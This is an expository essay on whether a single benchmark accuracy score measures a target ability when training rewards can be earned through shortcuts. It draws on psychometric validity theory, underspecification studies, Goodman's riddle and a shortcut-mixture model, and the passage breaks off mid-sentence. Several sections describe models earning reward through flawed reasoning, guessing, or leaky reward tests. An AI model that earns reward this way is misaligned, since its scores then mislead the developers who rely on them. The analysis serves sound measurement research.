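# Construct validity of a single accuracy score when training rewards are only partly aligned with the target ability

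## What it means for a benchmark score to measure an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and intelligence, and researchers who evaluate AI models have since adopted it because benchmarks raise the same difficulty. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers often report the result as a single number, accuracy, which is the share of items a model gets right. Readers take that number as a measure of something broader, such as reasoning or the ability to interpret images. This reading is especially hard to defend when the model could have earned its training reward in several ways, because it may have learned a mixture of the intended ability and other ways to reach the answer.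 A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much each contributed to the score.

A construct is an unobservable attribute. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and AI researchers extend the definition to models. An indicator is anything observable that an evaluator treats as evidence about the construct, so a benchmark score is one of many possible indicators. The target ability is the construct that a benchmark builder wants to measure, or that a developer wants training to produce.

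Whether a benchmark score is sufficient evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Someone might conclude that the system will also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook. Anyone can test that claim directly, and the two kinds of question share a good deal of technique. The same score gives far less support to the conclusion that the system has reached expert human mathematical reasoning, which is a claim about a construct.

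### How a model earns a reward and then a score

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a large collection of writing. Developers then commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a procedure assigns the attempt a number called the training reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and assigns the reward.

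Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a maths question whose answer is 42. A program gives 1 to each solution whose final answer is 42 and 0 to the rest, and the training algorithm makes the text of the successful solutions more likely relative to the others. This cycle is repeated over thousands of questions. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer, so a solution that derives 42 and one that guesses it from a quirk in the question's wording both receive 1. The guess is a shortcut, a way of earning reward or score without using the target ability. When a shortcut earns as much reward as the target ability on all the training data, the objective is underidentified, meaning that several different learned abilities satisfy it equally well.

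To score the trained model, an evaluator gives it held-out items, which are questions that the developers did not use in training. For a model $f$ and $n$ items, each with a question $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that are jointly sufficient for treating such a figure as an estimate of performance on new items: the items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, the luck of the draw accounts for roughly 2.5 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level.

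This guarantee covers only new items from the same source. If the question writers left the same quirk in the training items and the held-out items, the estimate is still correct, but it includes every correct answer the model reached by using that quirk as a shortcut.

### A repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, lists the usual things to vary: the occasion, the edition of the test, and the person who scores the responses. The benchmark equivalents are a second run, a new set of items of the same kind, and a different grader.

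Suppose the writers of a multiple-choice reading test make the correct option the longest one in 900 of 1,000 items. A program that always picks the longest option, without looking at the passage, scores 90% every time it takes the test. If the same writers produce a second edition with the same habit, the program will score about 90% again. The score is highly repeatable, but it does not measure the program's ability to read.

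Standard reliability statistics will not catch this because of how classical test theory defines a true score. Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that the true score is the average of a test taker's scores over replications of the test, and measurement error is the difference between one score and that average. A shortcut that works on every edition raises the average, so it becomes part of the true score, which need not reflect the construct at all. Lee and Harris also note that systematic bias in proficiency estimates can lower validity without lowering reliability, and that if the variance of this bias enters the reliability coefficient at all, it raises the coefficient.

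A test can be highly reliable even when most of the variance in its scores comes from something other than the ability it is meant to measure. In an invented example, the scores of a group of models on the reading test have a variance of 100 units. Differences in reading ability contribute 30 units, differences in how much each model exploits option length contribute 60, and chance contributes 10, with the three sources independent. The reliability coefficient, which is the share of variance not due to chance, is 0.90, but the share due to reading ability, the construct, is only 0.30.

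Cronbach and Meehl thought of the degree of construct validity as the proportion of a test's reliable variance that the construct accounts for. They warned that investigators can rarely compute this proportion and must usually settle for bounds. In their illustration, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that does call for some creativity, which suggests a tentative lower bound of 36% (0.60 squared). Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. This range is wide, but it is more informative than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid".

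### Two ways for a score to go wrong

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two major threats to construct validity and held that both operate in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct produces differences in scores.

Irrelevant variance can make a score too low or too high. Needlessly hard prose in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers, while extraneous clues in the items raise some people's scores, which Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness". His example is a sight-reading exercise in music, meant to test how well a performer plays unfamiliar music. A candidate who has already practiced the piece can play it well without being good at sight-reading. A shortcut that a model learned in training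 is another example of construct-irrelevant easiness.

Both threats occur in benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that a strict output format can itself be hard for a model, so a low score may reflect trouble with formatting. They also point to questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark built only from them leaves out calculation with awkward numbers.

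What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards made it part of a broader construct called "mathematical power". Similarly, recalling a known theorem seems to be a legitimate part of mathematical ability, while recalling the answer to the exact test question does not. An evaluator has to decide what the construct includes before calling anything a shortcut.

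### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have never agreed on what validity is. Three accounts dominate the discussion, and a benchmark builder would need to do different things under each.

Cronbach and Meehl tied the meaning of a construct to a "nomological network", a system of laws linking constructs to one another and to things people can observe. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but show almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition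 implausible. A benchmark builder who follows this account has to state which other scores should rise and fall with the new one and which should not, and then test enough models to check. A failed prediction does not show whether the fault lies in the new test, the other measure or the theory of the construct.

Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of an interpretation rather than of a test. On this view, evidence can support a stated interpretation of a test's scores for a stated use. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of the evidence, which critics thought stretched the concept too far. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's version to machine learning and write it as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that measurements on a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yield an inference $I$. The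 benchmark's builder must state the inference, list the assumptions, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When other researchers rebuilt the test set following the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also carried over to other image benchmarks much better than absolute scores did. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore defend using ImageNet to judge which models classify images better, but are wary of treating an ImageNet error rate as the error rate on image classification in general.

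The strictest account is causal. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation should then examine the process that leads from attribute to score, and correlations with other attributes matter much less. An earlier paper by the same three, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, shows what measurement means in statistical models with a single underlying variable: expected scores rise with that variable and, once it is fixed, depend systematically on nothing else. With $X$ for the score, $\theta$ for the ability and $S$ for use of a shortcut, the requirement is that

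$$E[X \mid \theta, S] = E[X \mid \theta]$$

Two models of equal ability should have the same expected score even if only one of them exploits the shortcut.

Under the network account, the longest-option program's 90% should arouse suspicion as soon as the program fails reading tests by other writers. Under the argument account, the 90% supports a prediction about further tests from the same writers but doesn't support a claim about reading. Under the causal account, the score doesn't measure reading ability, because a change in the program's reading ability would leave the score unchanged.

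### Which account suits claims about language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers who credit language models with capabilities such as reasoning should adopt the network account. He objects that the causal account requires reasoning to exist inside the model as a real attribute, and nobody has shown that it does. Interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, has mostly found them for narrow things like addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. He also objects that the argument account gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. It concentrates on what follows from a score, so a researcher could build a careful argument around a vague construct.

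Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human cognitive abilities with strong empirical support. Reasoning is one of the broad abilities in this hierarchy, above narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and check whether that score relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. For instance, it should correlate positively with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. If the data contradict a prediction, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, though he accepts that the theory may need revision.

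A defender of the argument account has a good answer, part of which appears in Freiesleben's own paper. Kane already granted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them, so the network can be one of the assumptions in $A$, backed by its own evidence. It would need that evidence because the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and Freiesleben concedes that applying its structure to language models is a substantial assumption. The defender can add that many useful claims involve no construct. For example, predicting accuracy on textbook algebra from accuracy on Olympiad problems requires a correlation but no theory of reasoning.

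The two accounts are closer than the title of Freiesleben's paper suggests, and he notes that others regard them as complementary. His case is strongest for statements like "this model reasons well", because someone has to say what reasoning should go along with before any evidence can count for or against them. But agreement with a network is weaker evidence than it may seem, since two benchmarks can correlate because they share a multiple-choice format. Psychologists address this problem with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between measures of several constructs, each measured by several methods. Freiesleben claims only that coherence is necessary for a network to be adequate, and that it partly justifies using psychological terms.

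### What benchmark builders do in practice

Most published benchmarks fall well short of any of these accounts. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences). Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers. A language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

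Reasoning was among the most common targets, accounting for 18.5% of the benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged that nearly half of those definitions were contested. Exact matching against a correct answer was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only method in 40.7%.

Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, even counting those that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, which is about the minimum that the network account would require. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of the papers could not tell whether a small gap between two scores was larger than expected by chance.

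These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the ones that developers feature most prominently. Still, coding errors could not plausibly raise the 16% figure above half.

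Bean and colleagues applied their own recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. Its creators presented it as a test of informal reasoning and acknowledged that it also requires reading comprehension. The problems require arithmetic too, and a single accuracy score covers all three skills. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some of the original questions had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for greater clarity when people use the score to support claims about logical reasoning.

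## How a training reward leaves the learned ability undetermined

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is a policy: a rule that gives every possible response to a question some probability. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to question $x$, $r(x,y)$ for the training reward, and $D$ for the training distribution, the source of the training questions. Training pushes the model towards a higher expected reward,

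$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

which is the average reward over many questions from $D$ and many attempts at each. For the 1-or-0 rewards of RLVR, *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods for language models, uses a set $C(x)$ that contains every response to $x$ with a correct final answer. The expected reward is then the average probability of landing in that set:

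$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\pi(C(x) \mid x)]$$

It makes no difference to this quantity which member of $C(x)$ the policy produces, be it a derivation or a lucky guess. The responses that the policy would give to questions outside $D$ make no difference either. Many policies can therefore reach the same value $v$, and together they form the set

$$\Pi_D(v) = \{\pi : J_D(\pi) = v\}$$

The training objective is underidentified when this set contains policies with different abilities. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known version of this definition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called the problem underspecification and defined it for predictive models with nearly equal, near-optimal performance.

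Held-out questions from $D$ cannot distinguish between the policies in $\Pi_D(v)$. If the evaluator scores answers by the same rule as the training program, each policy's expected accuracy is $J_D(\pi) = v$. A larger test narrows the margin of error around $v$, but the expected accuracies remain equal.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on a disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $\tau$ days. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/\tau$. Suppose the case counts show growth of 0.3 a day. Then $\beta = 0.5$ with $\tau = 5$ fits the data, and so does $\beta = 0.4$ with $\tau = 10$. More counts from the same early weeks would pin down the 0.3 more precisely, but not the pair. Yet under the first pair about 23% of the population is infected at the peak, and under the second about 40%. (In the simulation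 by D'Amour and colleagues, two fits to the same early data disagreed about the peak by orders of magnitude.)

Language models can also behave very differently at the same accuracy. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes a small model that had to find a minimal set of features with a limited number of queries, while a program scored its answers exactly. Its accuracy on held-out problems was 53% before reinforcement learning and 56% after, a difference well within chance. Before training, it averaged 3.5 exploratory probes and 25.5 checks per problem. Afterwards, it made no probes and 30 checks on every problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rewarding only accuracy reduced a small model's language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without lowering accuracy.

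### More data of the same kind

More training data helps if the shortcut earns less than the target ability. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out how much data this takes for models that learn from labelled examples. They treat learning as compression: from $N$ examples, an idealised learner picks the model $p$ with the lowest total cost

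$$L(p) + N \cdot d(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and $d(p)$ is the average number of bits per example that the model wastes by predicting imperfectly. Suppose the intended solution takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example. The learner switches to it after 50,000 examples. If the saving is 0.01 bits, the switch takes 500,000. If the shortcut predicts the training labels just as well, the saving is zero and no amount of data is enough.

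To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was easier to learn than its shape but less reliable, and with enough data the networks switched from colour to shape. In a second set-up, a watermark at the edge of the image predicted the label better than shape did but took longer to learn. With more data, these networks switched from shape to the watermark. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. So more data of the same kind favours whatever predicts best on $D$, which may not be the target ability. The exact switching formula may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but there too, adding more questions doesn't break a tie in expected reward.

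When several solutions earn the same reward, other factors determine which one a network learns. One is ease of learning, and the measure that Marty and colleagues use counts a model as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Architecture also matters. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which non-linear networks, particularly deep ones, were more biased towards easily available features. The starting model matters too, since earlier training can make a complicated solution easy to learn. In *Procedure without Judgment*, a second run started from an independently trained copy of the same model, with the same reward and settings, and ended at 6% accuracy instead of 56%. Its reward also fell, however, so the two runs did not end in a tie. The last factor is chance, mostly through the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such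 as the order of the training examples.

### Three kinds of partial alignment

A reward can be correct and still fail to pick out the target ability, because a shortcut can get the same reward on the training questions. Suppose every training photograph of a bird has trees in the background and every photograph of a car has buildings. A model rewarded for naming the object can get full marks from the background alone. The reward rule would correctly reward "bird" for a photograph of a bird in a street, but the training set has no such photograph. CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, is a well-known example of this problem.

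A different problem arises when the reward also pays for something other than the target ability. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the chance of a reward on a multiple-choice question into two parts:

$$\Pr[r=1] = \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{valid}]\Pr[\text{valid}] + \Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{flawed}]\Pr[\text{flawed}]$$

Here "valid" and "flawed" describe the model's reasoning. The paper models the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right option as $(1-\lambda)s + \lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's preference for the right option when the others look implausible. With four options, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, flawed reasoning succeeds 52.5% of the time. If 40% of attempts use valid reasoning, and valid reasoning always leads to the right option,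 the model earns a reward on 71.5% of attempts, and 44% of those rewards go to flawed reasoning.

Guo and colleagues also trained models on two-option questions and varied only the wrong option. Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.4% with the weakest available wrong option and 53.2% with the most tempting one, while Qwen2-7B reached 39.9% and 47.0%. The reward rule was the same throughout, so the gap comes from the choice of wrong option, plausibly because flawed reasoning earns more reward when the wrong option is weak.

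*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, notes that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model misread two magnets with their south poles facing each other, concluded that they attract, and still chose the right option. A reward for the final answer alone would reinforce that error. A right-or-wrong reward also gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026).

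Reward programs can also accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an audit of 2,821 cases in which the training tests rewarded code that stricter tests rejected. The code was actually wrong in 47.6% of them (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5%), while the rest included cases where the stricter test was at fault. But the study attributes the rewards from these leaks to selection rather than learning, so a leaky reward doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the leak.

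Finally, training can change the score even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for putting its final answer in a box. The model solves 70% of the problems but boxes only 60% of its answers, right and wrong alike. The grader counts only boxed answers, so the model scores 42%. After training, it boxes every answer and scores 70%, although it is no better at mathematics. If a coin flip decides the reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so $\Pi_D(1/2)$ contains every policy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such random rewards to probe what a model can do.

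### Identical training, different models

Before 2020, researchers often explained a model's failures outside its training data by a conflict between the data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the best predictor for that dataset had to use them. If such conflicts fully explained these failures, two runs of the same training procedure should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by repeating training and changing little more than the random seed.

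In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the training data determined some abilities much more tightly than others.

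In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times, then trained each version 20 times to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on this task. They then tested the models on sentences that identified one person by profession and whose wording settled the answer, so the pronoun's gender should not have mattered. For each model, they measured how much the gender changed its answer for each profession and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models. Models with almost the same accuracy relied on a gender stereotype to quite different degrees, and accuracy did not reliably predict which ones relied on it most.

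*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a modern speech model trained six times, with different random seeds, on 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks. On held-out audiobook speech, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of more varied recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks had the highest error rate.

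Ginjala and colleagues also found that the variation between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37 when they increased the data from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean speech. Adding 500 hours of more varied speech reduced the variation, and the number of comparisons in which the seed mattered more than a deliberate design change fell from 23 of 30 to 6. They could not establish whether the variety or the amount of speech caused the reduction.

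Whether a seed that does well on one test set also does well on another depends on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds on two test sets, using a measure of how well a model provably withstands small changes to its input. The correlation between results on the two sets was at least 0.966 for models of handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for another image dataset. Picking the best of several runs may therefore work only in some settings. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

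Changing the seed reveals only the solutions that training happens to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately looked for the others in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They built images from four tiles (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle), and in training any one tile was enough to give the label. They then tested each model on four sets of images, each with a different tile as the only one that still matched the label. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 99.8% when that tile was the digit and about 50%, or chance, on the other three sets.

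Teney and colleagues next trained eight networks together, with penalties that pushed them to rely on different features, followed by a round of separate training. The best of these reached 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles, close to what direct training on each tile achieved. The information had been in the training images all along. (The tie here is between labelling rules. A small network learns the digit rule much more accurately than the vehicle rule, which helps explain why ordinary training settles on digits.)

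Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the training distribution cannot identify the model that will do best elsewhere. Some other researchers recommend choosing models by that accuracy, and Teney and colleagues accept that this may work as a rule of thumb, with limits that nobody yet understands. *ODP-Bench* (2025) points to one such limit. Methods for predicting a model's performance on new data failed when an irrelevant attribute was strongly linked to the label. Without that link, the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

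In a test of tumour detection in tissue images, Teney and colleagues found that accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict accuracy at new ones. But fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals were enough to predict accuracy there almost perfectly.

### Goodman's new riddle of induction

The logical problem is older than machine learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined that every emerald examined before some future time $t$ is green. He then called an object "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald examined after $t$. Examining more emeralds before $t$ cannot show which hypothesis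 is true. In the terms of this section, "green" and "grue" are two policies with the same expected reward, and the emeralds examined before $t$ are the training distribution.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's riddle to AI benchmarks. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. One could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as skill at answering questions about supplied texts, or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions can fit every scored item. They lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law, and more questions written under the same rules may not show which description is right. Goodman's answer was entrenchment, the idea that people rightly prefer predicates that have been used successfully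 in past predictions. Reynolds doesn't rely on any single criterion. He asks evaluators to state which unobserved cases they are extending a result to, and to test the differences that could make the extension fail.

An evaluator can write a question today on which the rival descriptions of a model predict different answers, whereas Goodman's observer has to wait until $t$ to test rival hypotheses.

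### Does the simplest solution usually win?

One might reply that the riddle rarely matters in practice. "Green" is simpler than "grue", and neural networks tend to learn the simpler of the solutions that fit their training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this tendency to explain why very flexible models predict new data well. If the target ability is usually the simplest way to earn the reward, networks will usually learn it rather than another ability that earns the same reward.

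But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the options. A speaker who starts with "grue" and a matching word for the opposite case must mention a time to define "green". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that for any theory that fits the data, some language makes it simple, and that no solution to the riddle is widely accepted. He proposes comparing complexity only between formulations whose basic quantities are directly measurable. For a neural network, the architecture and earlier training effectively fix the language, so they determine which solution is easier to learn. That solution may not be the one a person would find natural.

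The mathematical support for the reply is also weaker than it looks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations of deep learning instead appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training returns, and no theorem connects that simplicity to good predictions on new data. The classical theorems also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so they couldn't settle a choice within $\Pi_D(v)$.

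In experiments, the simple solution is often the wrong one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Shah and colleagues joined an image of a digit to an image of a vehicle, with both halves matching the label. None of the networks they trained used the vehicle, regardless of the network's size or how they adjusted the training. The 2026 paper qualifies this result, using a method that selects the most important features to find networks that do use the vehicle. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that relied on a few coarse image features even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

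A preference for simplicity can help too. In the watermark experiment, it kept networks using the intended feature until they had enough data to learn the watermark. Large language models have seen so much text before reinforcement learning that the target ability may well be the easiest route to the reward. So the reply is right that ties don't break at random, but developers have to find out which way a tie breaks for each task and starting model.

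### When two sound inferences do not make a chain

People rarely stop at the claim that a model will do well on similar questions. They go on to infer an ability, and from the ability they infer good performance at work. Reynolds argues that each step can have good support while the whole argument has none:

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $\text{Warr}(C)$ means that the evidence for inference $C$ is strong enough for its intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the argument consisting of inference $C_1$ followed by inference $C_2$.

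Sometimes two good results do not show that a tool is reliable, even together. In an example from Reynolds, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions about supplied texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool. Neither study measured omissions. If the tool overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the memos are defective.

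The argument can fail even when both studies cover the same systems and requests. Reynolds imagines that systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors in their drafts, and that lawyers catch 90% of all draft errors. Suppose a high-scoring system makes 10 errors per 100 drafts and a low-scoring one makes 40. Applying the 90% rate to each system suggests that 1 and 4 errors will remain. But suppose the high-scoring system mostly omits cases, and lawyers catch only 5 of its 10 errors, while the low-scoring system invents citations, and they catch all 40. The overall catch rate is still 90%, yet 5 errors remain from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one.

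The usual argument from training to ability has a similar weakness. A developer may have good evidence that RLVR raised a model's accuracy on held-out questions, and psychologists may have good evidence that people who answer such questions correctly reason well. But the psychologists studied people who had no access to the shortcut. To conclude that the model reasons well, the developer also needs evidence that correct answers still go with good reasoning in models that could have earned their reward without it.

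## How one accuracy figure mixes several abilities

Suppose a language model solves a test item by the target ability with probability $t$. If that fails, it uses a shortcut with probability $s$, and if it does neither, it gets the item wrong. On aligned items, where the shortcut leads to the right answer, both routes earn a point. On conflict items, where the shortcut leads to a wrong answer, only the target ability does. The expected accuracies are therefore

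$$a_{\text{aligned}} = t + (1-t)s \qquad\qquad a_{\text{conflict}} = t$$

A model with $t = 0.8$ and $s = 0$ scores 0.80 on aligned items without using the shortcut. A model with $t = 0.2$ and $s = 0.75$ also scores 0.80 on these items ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75$), but three-quarters of its correct answers come from the shortcut. On conflict items, the first model still scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.20.

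The aligned score gives one equation with two unknowns, $t$ and $s$. Any $t$ between 0 and 0.80 satisfies it when $s = (0.80 - t)/(1 - t)$, so the score sets only an upper limit of 0.80 on $t$, the target ability. If a fraction $c$ of the test items are conflict items, the overall accuracy is $t + (1-c)(1-t)s$. The last column of the table uses $c = 0.1$.

| $t$ | $s$ | Aligned items | Conflict items | Test with 10% conflict items |
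|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |

A few conflict items in a test reveal little of the difference. Someone comparing scores of 0.80 and 0.74 would probably think the second model was slightly worse at the task, even though it uses the target ability to solve only a quarter as many items. Scoring the aligned and conflict items separately would recover both unknowns, if the evaluator can tell them apart.

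Psychologists have used a close relative of this model since 1991, when Larry Jacoby introduced the process dissociation procedure to separate deliberate recollection from automatic familiarity. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces the procedure to Jacoby's view that no task draws on a single process. In one of the experiments that led up to it, people read 40 names aloud, and the experimenters then told them that none of the names was famous. People who had read the names while doing a second task later called them famous more often than they did new, equally obscure names, while people who had read them with full attention did so less often. Familiarity is a decent shortcut for judging fame, but the experimenters had made the old names familiar without making them famous, which turned them into conflict items.

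### What changes when the assumptions fail

The two-parameter model makes strong assumptions. Relaxing one usually adds another unknown, so it makes a single accuracy figure harder to interpret.

When there are only two possible answers, a model that doesn't give the shortcut's answer on a conflict item must give the right one, so we can't assume that a model is wrong whenever it uses neither route. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a psychology study of how people judge what they and others can see, reflects this in its equation for the chance of an error on a conflict trial, $A(1-C)$, where $C$ is the probability that the controlled process succeeds and $A$ is the probability that the automatic one operates. With $C = 0.2$ and $A = 0.75$, accuracy on conflict trials is $1 - 0.6 = 0.40$, twice the 0.20 in the table.

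Accuracy on conflict items also depends on which route takes priority. Psychologists often assume that the controlled process dominates and the automatic one decides only when control fails, as in the task described in *ABrox*, where people tell guns from tools under time pressure. A language model might instead use the shortcut whenever it is available and fall back on the target ability otherwise. Its accuracy on aligned items would be the same, since $s + (1-s)t = t + (1-t)s$. But its accuracy on conflict items would drop to $(1-s)t$, which is 0.05 for the model with $t = 0.2$ and $s = 0.75$.

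Another assumption is that the model never errs when it applies the target ability. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of similar models of moral judgment, calls this the infallibility assumption and argues that those models are not mathematically identifiable without it. A model that applies the right method to every item but slips on a fifth of them scores 0.80, the same as a model that knows the method for only four-fifths of the items and never slips. Neither model uses a shortcut, but they probably need different further training.

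The equations also treat $t$ and $s$ as the same for every item. If they vary, the expected accuracy on aligned items becomes

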